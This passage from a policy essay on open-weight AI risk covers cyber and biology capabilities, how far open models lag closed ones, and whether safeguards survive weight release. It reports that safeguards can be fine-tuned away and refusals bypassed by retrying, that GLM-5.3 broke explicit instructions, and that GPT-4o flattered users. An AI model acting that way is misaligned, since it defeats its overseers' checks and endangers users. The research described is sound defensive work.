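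Anthropic's figures need an outside check because it competes with Z.ai. CAISI had already published one on 17 September, which called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also ranks it first among open models, using an index of hacking tests run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Irregular called GLM-5.3's performance in its simulated attacks the strongest it had recorded for an open-weight model. These groups broadly support Anthropic's account of what the model can do, though they disagree about how far it is behind the frontier.

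Irregular's tests also revealed a fault in GLM-5.3 that matters more to defenders than to attackers. According to Help Net Security, the model repeatedly wrote out code it remembered from training to get the right answer, even though Irregular's researchers had explicitly told it not to. A criminal may mind an occasional broken rule less than a hospital, which would be unwise to let such a model operate freely on its own network.

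### The race after a patch

Two of Anthropic's experiments suggest how GLM-5.3 could affect the time defenders have to respond. The attack that used newly found browser flaws took the model about a day and a researcher less than an hour. The $20.40 attack by GLM-5.3-Flash, which started from public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw, took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes.

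The cheaper experiment is more worrying because it undermines patching, which makes software comparatively easy to defend. Attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong with the old version and use that against anyone who hasn't updated. Chrome updates itself, so most users have some protection soon after Google issues a fix. But Anthropic's researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in network device software, which people often leave unpatched for months or years.

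The same models can help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's researchers reported the browser flaws to the browser's maintainer. Outside tests of GLM-5.2 give a better idea of what an ordinary security team might gain. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports a test by the security company Semgrep of how well the model finds a common web flaw that lets users see other people's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms, while two set-ups using Claude scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own system, which combined models with specialised tools, scored between 53% and 61%.

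In a separate test by the software company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security problems, more than any other open-weight model. Claude Opus solved 35 with the help of Graphistry's tools. A team that already has good tools and skilled staff will therefore get much more from a model than a small hospital would, and a professional criminal gang probably has the same advantage over an amateur. Defenders can at least run an open model on confidential code without sending the code to anyone else.

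### Looking for real attacks

There is little public evidence that anyone has used an open-weight model in a serious cyberattack. The best lead is a finding by the security company Dream, reported by Axios, that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that directs a model through a task, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the finding is not clear evidence of an attack with open weights.

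The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is much better documented, but OpenAI's closed models carried it out. Hugging Face used open-weight models in fending it off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article from MIT Technology Review, reports that Hugging Face relied on an open model to analyse the attack because its questions set off the security filters of closed ones.

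This is a strong example of how openness helps defenders, because Hugging Face needed help immediately and its questions looked like an attacker's. Trusted access might have worked as well if the company had already been approved for it. A company that first applies during a break-in has to wait for a decision, but it can use an open model straight away.

The lack of known attacks is only slightly reassuring. A company that hosts a model can search its records for misuse, but nobody keeps such records for a model running on a criminal's own server. The victim may find malicious code but be unable to tell what wrote it. GLM-5.3 is also very recent. With 753 billion parameters, it needs expensive hardware, which may have put off amateurs, though a professional gang could rent it.

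### Novices in a biology laboratory

For biology, the most direct evidence is a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It tested whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work, since a model that does well in a written exam may still give poor guidance in the lab. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic material.

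Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The models seemed to help somewhat with individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of people with a model succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though that difference could be due to chance. In a later analysis, the researchers estimated that a model made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

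The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter, because its results are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of success. Only nine people completed the work, so a few more successes in one group would have changed the result considerably.

The trial's results also may not hold for newer models, and only another trial could settle whether they do. The participants worked in the summer of 2025, before the models that caused alarm in 2026 existed. A better model might give clearer instructions or work out from a photograph why an experiment had failed, but it might make no difference if what beginners lack is hands-on practice.

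A trial of beginners also leaves out the people who might benefit most. Shevlane and Dafoe would expect these to be people who can already do laboratory work but couldn't plan the whole project, such as a biology graduate with the wrong specialism. A model that doesn't help a complete beginner might still supply what such a person lacks.

### Why vaccines take longer than patches

Even if a model helped biological attackers no more than it helped hackers, its release could do more damage in biology, because defence is slower there. A software company can test a patch, copy it at almost no cost and send it to millions of users overnight. If the patch causes trouble, the company can withdraw it. A vaccine has to be safe for healthy people, so its makers test it on thousands of volunteers and wait for the results. Factories then have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to each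 person.

Covid-19 shows how long this takes when nearly everything goes well. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine in the West eleven months later. That was extraordinarily fast, but most people still had to wait until well into 2021 or later for a dose. In the illustration above, an eleven-month delay more than doubled the harm over the year, even though the defence eventually protected 80% of targets. For some viruses, there may be no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, for which scientists still haven't found one after decades.

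Knowing how to make a virus is also less useful to defenders than knowing about a software flaw. Finding a flaw is much of the work of fixing it, but instructions for making a virus don't explain how to make a vaccine. Health officials did want the details of the bird flu experiments in 2012 so that they could watch for dangerous mutations, but such a warning only helps if there is time to act on it.

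Evidence about biology will also come more slowly. Attackers try to break into computers every day, so if open models are making them more successful, security companies should eventually notice. Biological attacks are so rare that there may be no warning before a very bad one. A developer can reasonably release a model with modest hacking skills and watch what happens, but it would be reckless to find out that way whether a model can help start an epidemic.

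Some biological defences can be updated like software, and these are the best candidates for quick protection. When Wittmann and colleagues found that AI-designed toxins could get past the screening of DNA orders, the makers of the screening software could update it without treating anyone. Nobody knows how to stop the spread of a new virus that quickly, but an update at a few companies can make it harder to buy the DNA needed to build one.

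## How much time withholding buys

The companies that screen DNA orders had time to repair their software because the researchers kept their discovery quiet. Developers who withhold a model or a method usually hope to give other defenders the same kind of time to prepare. Developers can rarely keep their work from everyone for good, so the benefit depends on how soon somebody else produces an equivalent and on what defenders do in the meantime.

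### How others catch up

Rival laboratories often make the same discovery independently because they read the same papers and work on the same problems. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute has seen. Sixteen days is too short to copy a model, so OpenAI must have done most of the development before Anthropic's announcement.

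Outsiders can also distil a hosted model, but only once they have access to it. Stealing the weights ends the delay immediately, because the thief doesn't need to do any research.

Merely learning that something works can persuade a rival laboratory to put more money into it. It is hard to tell how many months this saves, because the laboratory can usually also learn from papers and products.

A precaution against one of these routes may do nothing about the others. If a company guards its weights, a rival can still find the method, and customers can distill the model even if the method stays secret. To keep news of its successes from spreading, a company would have to stop announcing them, which is difficult if it needs investors and customers.

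### Four dated cases

In each of these cases, a developer withheld a model's weights and somebody else later released a model that could do much the same.

| Withheld model | Open equivalent | Interval | How close the match was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full GPT-2, February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, August 2019 | 6 months | Same size, built from OpenAI's published description |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3 405B | More than a year | Similar ability on one set of tasks |
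| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | The first really capable open model of its kind, but not fully equal |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | About 4½ months | Nearly equal on one test of exploiting flaws |

The intervals for GPT-4 and o1-preview come from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. The last comparison uses the ExploitBench results that Kumari reported.

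GPT-4 probably took longest to match because few others could afford to train anything like it. By Epoch AI's estimates, it needed about 26 times as much computing power as the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released four months later. Better methods have since reduced the computing power needed. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 needed about a fifth as much as GPT-4 and scored far higher on Epoch's general index. A developer can't stop this progress by withholding a model, so many others may be able to build in a year or two what only a rich company can build today.

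These four cases can't show how long a typical secret lasts. The table can't include methods that nobody has reproduced, some of which outsiders may not know exist, so the intervals look shorter than they should. An interval could also be too long if a government or company matched the model earlier and kept quiet about it.

### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI measured more systematically how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It gave hacking tests to two of the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models with similar results.

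The first set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Of these, 18 were suitable for a technically educated person with little experience of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

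In the second test, each model had ten runs at attacking The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network that the British and American institutes later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

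AISI concluded from these results that open models were 4 to 7 months behind. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The new range slightly understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must have been more than seven months.

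The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which might partly make up for a lower success rate. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its costs may have differed.

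AISI stated several limits. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It gave the simulated networks less weight than the narrow tasks because it had fewer of them. It tested only hacking, so its results don't establish the lag in biology or other fields. It also warned that open models might take longer to repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3's result on ExploitBench suggests that they didn't take much longer, at least for that skill.

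### Why the measurements differ

The US government's testers found a similar lag in hacking and a longer one overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar to Opus 4.6, which is four months older, in hacking and to GPT-5.2, which is six months older, overall. The overall rating also covers software engineering, science and mathematics.

Developers who train a model with public tests in mind make it look closer to the frontier than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model translates a program into another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The tests also differ in other ways, so training may not explain the whole difference. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the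 gap between open models and the frontier by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some companies that host open models run them badly, which lowers their scores and can make the gap look larger than it is.

This may help explain the disagreement about how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro is. CAISI put it about eight months behind across nine tests, two of them kept from developers, while AISI put it five months behind on narrow hacking tasks.

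Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It was three months in Epoch AI's earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch counts an open model as having caught up when the closed model is "not significantly better", meaning the open model has at least a 5% chance of being as good. This definition shortens the lag. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model five months older, scored 153.5. Both estimates are uncertain by several points, so the two models might be equal. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher, the average lag would have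 been six months.

Epoch gives two further reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, and companies don't always release their best closed models.

A lag also measures only how long ago a closed model reached the level an open model has now. On another general index, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a version of GPT that was 3.4 months older. But the best closed model at the time scored 60, and nobody could tell from the 3.4-month lag when an open model would reach that score. Epoch found that the best open models were on average 8 points behind on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to make that much progress.

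### Measurements since the summer

In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, and calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would soon catch up. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the trend is hard to reconcile with Epoch's average lag, which had grown slightly.

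The figures for GLM-5.3 are less consistent. CAISI put it about four months behind in hacking, while Barry put it six to seven months behind in October. The choice of tests may partly explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Epoch's hacking index as a combination of about fifteen tests that mostly measure how well a model can build exploits, and GLM-5.3 was weaker at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Irregular's simulated attacks suggest an even longer lag. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression that Irregular first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was eight months older.

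The most recent figures come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a summary in Japanese, reports that most leading open models since May 2024 were two to six months behind closed models on the day they came out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind. By 3 December the successor was still the best open model, but the closed model it had matched was 93 days old. Release-day figures therefore show the lag at its shortest, because it grows until the next open model appears. Epoch's daily average avoids this problem.

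| Measurement | What it covers | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 for GLM-5.2, more than 7 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 in hacking, 6 overall |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open model each day | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
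| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 in hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability on release day | Mostly 2 to 6 |

The lag also varies between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch's test of how well models understand IKEA furniture assembly. A developer who wants to know how long withholding can delay a particular danger should therefore measure the lag in the relevant skill.

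An attacker with modest equipment has to wait longer than any of these figures suggest. Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised processors in its setup for running Kimi K3. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware took up to a year to match the frontier.

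### What a few months are worth

An invented repair rate can show what difference the lag makes. Suppose that defenders get a powerful model first and start repairing their systems at once, and that the share repaired after t months is

1 − exp(−t/6).

Under this formula, defenders repair about 15% of the remaining systems each month. If an equally strong open model appears after 4 months, they have repaired 49% of systems by then. The figure is 69% after 7 months and 81% after 10. Shortening the lag from 10 months to 4 raises the share of systems still exposed from 19% to 51%.

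The result changes a great deal if defenders behave differently.

| What defenders do | Repaired after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start at once | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| Start three months late, then work at the same rate | 15% | 49% | 69% |
| Start at once but work four times as slowly | 15% | 25% | 34% |
| Never learn what to repair | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Defenders who start three months late need a seven-month lag to do what they could have done in four. They may lose those three months waiting for approval to use a model, hiring staff or persuading a manager that the threat is real. If they never learn what to repair, a longer lag still postpones the attacks, but the systems are just as exposed when it ends.

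The formula gives every system equal weight, but repairing a popular browser protects far more people than repairing a local shop's website. It also counts repairs that defenders would have made anyway, which exaggerates the value of the delay. And it assumes that a repaired system stays safe, although people keep writing new code and stronger models find flaws that earlier ones missed.

### Firefox's head start

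Mozilla is the best example of a defender that used its time well. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. According to Anthropic, those 14 were almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla had fixed in all of 2025. Hundreds of millions of users got the fixes in Firefox 148.

Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the better model and the company's improved methods of directing models and filtering out useless reports. A defender that gets access to a strong model still has to learn how to use it, and Mozilla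 already had some practice.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", though they may have to put everything else aside. Mozilla could do that because it has a professional security team and can send updates directly to its users. Even so, it missed dozens of serious flaws in Firefox that GPT-6 Cyber later found.

Security fixes can also help attackers if they become public too early. In October, Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned them into exploits that worked after a single click, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months because some users are slow to update, but GLM-5.3 needed only the fixes.

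### Futile, or more urgent

Some people think a lag of a few months makes withholding pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with a call for organisations to prepare from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. As he understood them, the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users. On this view, companies and governments should work on better defences and stop arguing about who may use Mythos.

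AISI draws a different lesson from the same trend. It describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and a shorter lag gives them more reason to use that time well. The invented repair rate partly supports this. One more month lets defenders repair another 3% of all systems if the lag is ten months, and another 8% if it is four.

The delay helps defenders only if they start work at once. If they need three months to get ready and a developer can delay an open equivalent by only two, they have no time for repairs before it appears. Mozilla was ready, so the months before GLM-5.3 appeared were valuable to it. A small hospital that spent those months waiting for approval may have gained only a later start to the attacks.

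The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos of SaferAI, who opposes the open release of dangerous abilities because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Delangue has a good point where one defender's work protects many others, as it does with a browser, but Papadatos's argument is stronger for systems that each organisation has to repair for itself.

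The most useful evidence would be the share of serious flaws that defenders had fixed, and the share of users who had installed the fixes, by the day an equally strong open model appeared. The delay was probably worthwhile if, by the end of August, Project Glasswing's partners had fixed most of the flaws they found, and attacks using similar flaws rose only after that. It would look futile if most of the flaws were still unfixed, or if criminals had already been using an equally strong model stolen or built in secret.

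In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but a Z.ai model nearly matched it on one test in less than three months. If other open models arrive that quickly, a plan that staggers defenders' access over a year would leave the later groups with no head start.

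## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

If a developer could release a model that stayed safe no matter who downloaded it, much of the case for withholding weights would disappear. Researchers and small companies would get nearly all the benefits of openness, the model couldn't help criminals, and defenders would hardly need a head start.

No known safeguard is permanent once a model's weights are released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them difficult. How difficult depends on the attacker. A safeguard that costs $1,000 to remove might deter a bored teenager, but not a criminal gang. If removing it cost as much as training a similar model from scratch, an attacker would gain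 very little from having the weights.

### What a host gives up

A company that hosts a model can use several safeguards at once, but most of them work only while the model stays on its servers.

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters on requests and answers | The host runs them alongside the model | Lost, because users can run the model without them |
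| Monitoring | The host searches its records for signs of misuse | Lost, because the model runs on the user's machine |
| Account bans | The host cuts off a user who breaks the rules | Lost, because nobody needs an account |
| Repair and withdrawal | The host replaces the model or switches it off | Lost for every copy already downloaded |
| Trained refusal | The model declines harmful requests | Remains until someone removes it |
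| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the dangerous material | Remains until someone supplies the material |

Some people use open-weight models through a company that applies its own filters, but an attacker can run the same model elsewhere.

Withdrawal also helps when a developer makes an honest mistake. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model. After an update in April 2025, outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI couldn't have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

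Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they survive the release, but AISI thinks someone who has the weights can often reverse them easily. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already made thousands of versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some models barely need altering. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking in July 2026, their safeguards hardly got in the way. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal.

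Developers have also tried "unlearning", which means training a finished model to forget a subject. This usually hides the knowledge without removing it, and a little further training brings it back. The more promising approaches start during the model's original training.

### Leaving biology out

The simplest approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter first searched every document for terms common in research relevant to biological weapons. A document with at least two such terms went to a small AI classifier, which decided whether to remove it. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of those in the main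 stage of training.

The team then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was a poor measure of knowledge, because always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no apparent decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

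The researchers tested whether the filtered models could regain the missing knowledge by training them on the kind of text that had been removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), covering about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). That was more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the effects of the other methods.

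This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens isn't much training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that training on that many tokens would cost about $50. They treat that much training as enough to reverse the filter, whereas O'Brien and colleagues reported only that their models had resisted it. Reversing the filter may therefore cost more than $50, but it would have to cost vastly more to stop a serious attacker.

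O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the right text being hard to get. The dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This is a good argument when only a few experts have the information, but a weak one when the information is already in a library. It also gives some support to the proposal for tiered access to new biological data, since an attacker can't train a model on data he can't get.

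### Have others found the same?

Other researchers have confirmed that filtering lasts longer than unlearning, but nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reached that conclusion with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Anthropic filtered harmful documents out of a model's training data and found no significant loss in tests of general knowledge, code and prose. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and they suspect that its effectiveness depends heavily on how a developer filters. Developers seldom publish enough detail about their filtering to check this.

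Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is slow and expensive. She said the large companies could easily afford it, but they keep their training data secret for competitive and copyright reasons.

Filtering training data also seems to prevent models from learning facts but not behaviour. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because explaining a laboratory technique requires precise knowledge found in only a few documents, while being offensive requires no special knowledge.

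### Viruses and protein models

Among AI models that learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text, the best-known case of deliberately excluding training data is Evo 2, which learns from DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Maiwald and colleagues report that another team later trained Evo 2 on excluded genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But nobody had built an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was impossible to tell how much effect the exclusion had or how much of that effect the extra training reversed.

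Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The models trained without them were worse at predicting viral sequences, especially at the larger sizes, and almost no worse at predicting others. The researchers then trained these filtered models on the viral sequences they had left out. Even the largest model recovered its ability to predict viral sequences with about $80 or less of computing time, with a slight loss of ability on non-viral proteins.

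The filter also affected some virus families more than others. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results, filtering lowered the largest model's average score on viral proteins by 0.124. Most of this drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Filtering barely affected predictions for the family that includes influenza, where the score fell by only 0.018.

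These results are discouraging for biological models, which are small and usually open. Large public databases contain the sequences filtered out of their training data, so these models lack the protection that a shortage of text might give a filtered language model. A filter might still stop a biologist from misusing a biological model by accident, or hinder someone who can run it but not retrain it.

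### Training a model to resist

Other methods are meant to make the model itself hard to retrain. "Circuit breaking", for example, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. Designers often report that their methods withstand retraining on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack these methods, even the best last only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues decided against testing one well-known method, TAR, partly because earlier studies had found both problems with it.

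Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to build in the resistance from the start. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical, again using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. With about 1 billion parameters, a model protected by filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while one with the extra steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may grow further with size. The extra steps hardly changed the model's general performance, but it did somewhat worse on biology questions than the model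 with filtering alone.

The extra steps raised the amount of text an attacker needs to retrain the model from the length of one short novel to that of about twenty. This is an encouraging research direction, but it is no obstacle to anyone who can retrain a model. The paper appeared only in November 2026, and no outside group is known to have attacked the method.

Filtering alone looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where models withstood 300 million tokens, but the two studies used different models, subjects and measures. Perhaps a model learns the style of medical papers, which helps it predict them, long before it learns enough facts to answer hard questions. Two safeguards can be compared by number of tokens only if the tests were the same.

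There may also be no general way to guarantee that safeguards survive release. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that perfect filtering ensures a model has learned nothing from the excluded documents, but doesn't determine how fast the model would learn from them later. In its experiments, the researchers could change the speed of later learning without removing any more data or changing how the released model behaved.

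### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering removes knowledge from the model for every user, including vaccine researchers, so a developer who also wanted to serve them would have to train a second model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between Anthropic and the company AE Studio, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to get both models from a single training run.

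A method called GRAM adds small groups of artificial neurons, called modules, to every layer of a model. Each module is assigned to one sensitive subject, such as virology. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it reads about virology, the virology module always learns, but the shared part of the model learns only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete before releasing the weights. The developer can also keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. With four modules, there are 16 possible combinations of modules to keep or delete.

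The most realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data, with little effect on general performance. Training took no more compute than training a single ordinary model. Results were similar at sizes up to 5 billion parameters, though the team trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

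GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, which is closer to real conditions. Filtering lets unlabelled virology through, and the whole model learns it, whereas with GRAM much of it still ended up in the right module. Even so, the GRAM model kept considerable knowledge of the removed subjects. After removal, it predicted text on them as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered model.

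GRAM resisted further training about as well as filtering did, but the attacker in this test had only 0.5 million tokens, about 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect that one with more data or computing power could recover some of what was removed. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

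Roland and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. Larger models lost more of their knowledge of the removed subject, relative to what they would have had without the removal, but they were still better at it than smaller models. This matters more as models grow, because a developer might remove a large share of a very capable model's knowledge of virology and still release a model that is better at virology than any earlier open model.

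In the July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei mentioned modular training as a possible way to make open weights safer. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company hasn't used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. Other groups have worked on related methods, but no independent replication of the GRAM results is known.

### Giving the model the textbook

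A model can still use information about a subject that was filtered out of its training data if a user supplies that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of an AI model, and their filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

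A person who has the right paper probably doesn't need a model to learn a simple fact, and O'Brien and colleagues think search tools may limit how much a model adds. But a beginner who can't follow a long procedure may still need a capable model, which could explain the steps and adapt them to his equipment. A model that lacks this knowledge may also be worse at finding the right papers, as beginners are. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

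Hacking ability is even harder to remove. To exploit a flaw or repair it, a model has to understand what the program does and where it goes wrong. A developer could leave guides to breaking into networks out of the training data, but could hardly leave out programming. Z.ai was surprised that GLM-5.3's ability to exploit flaws grew along with its ability to find them.

The results for GRAM's cybersecurity module leave this objection unanswered. The researchers trained the module on academic papers about security, networks and operating systems, then measured how well the model predicted such papers. It predicted them less well without the module. The test didn't establish whether a strong programming model would also lose the ability to attack a program whose code it can read, which is the ability that matters for the open-weight models that worried governments in 2026.

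### What nobody knows how to do yet

Casper and colleagues, including several AISI researchers, list 16 open problems in this field, some of which concern filtering training data. Nobody can reliably predict whether a model will work out something dangerous from harmless documents, or whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. A filter also has to work in every language the model reads.

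Most studies test a safeguard only by training the model further, although there are other ways to alter a model. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, caused by researchers using different attacks and measures of success. It offers a common set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models. A shared test should at least make it harder for developers to test only against attacks their models survive.

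Developers have published little about making safeguards that survive the release of weights. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in a few sentences. Only gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone alters the model, and none mentioned training to resist alteration. Some companies may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't rely on safeguards that companies haven't disclosed.

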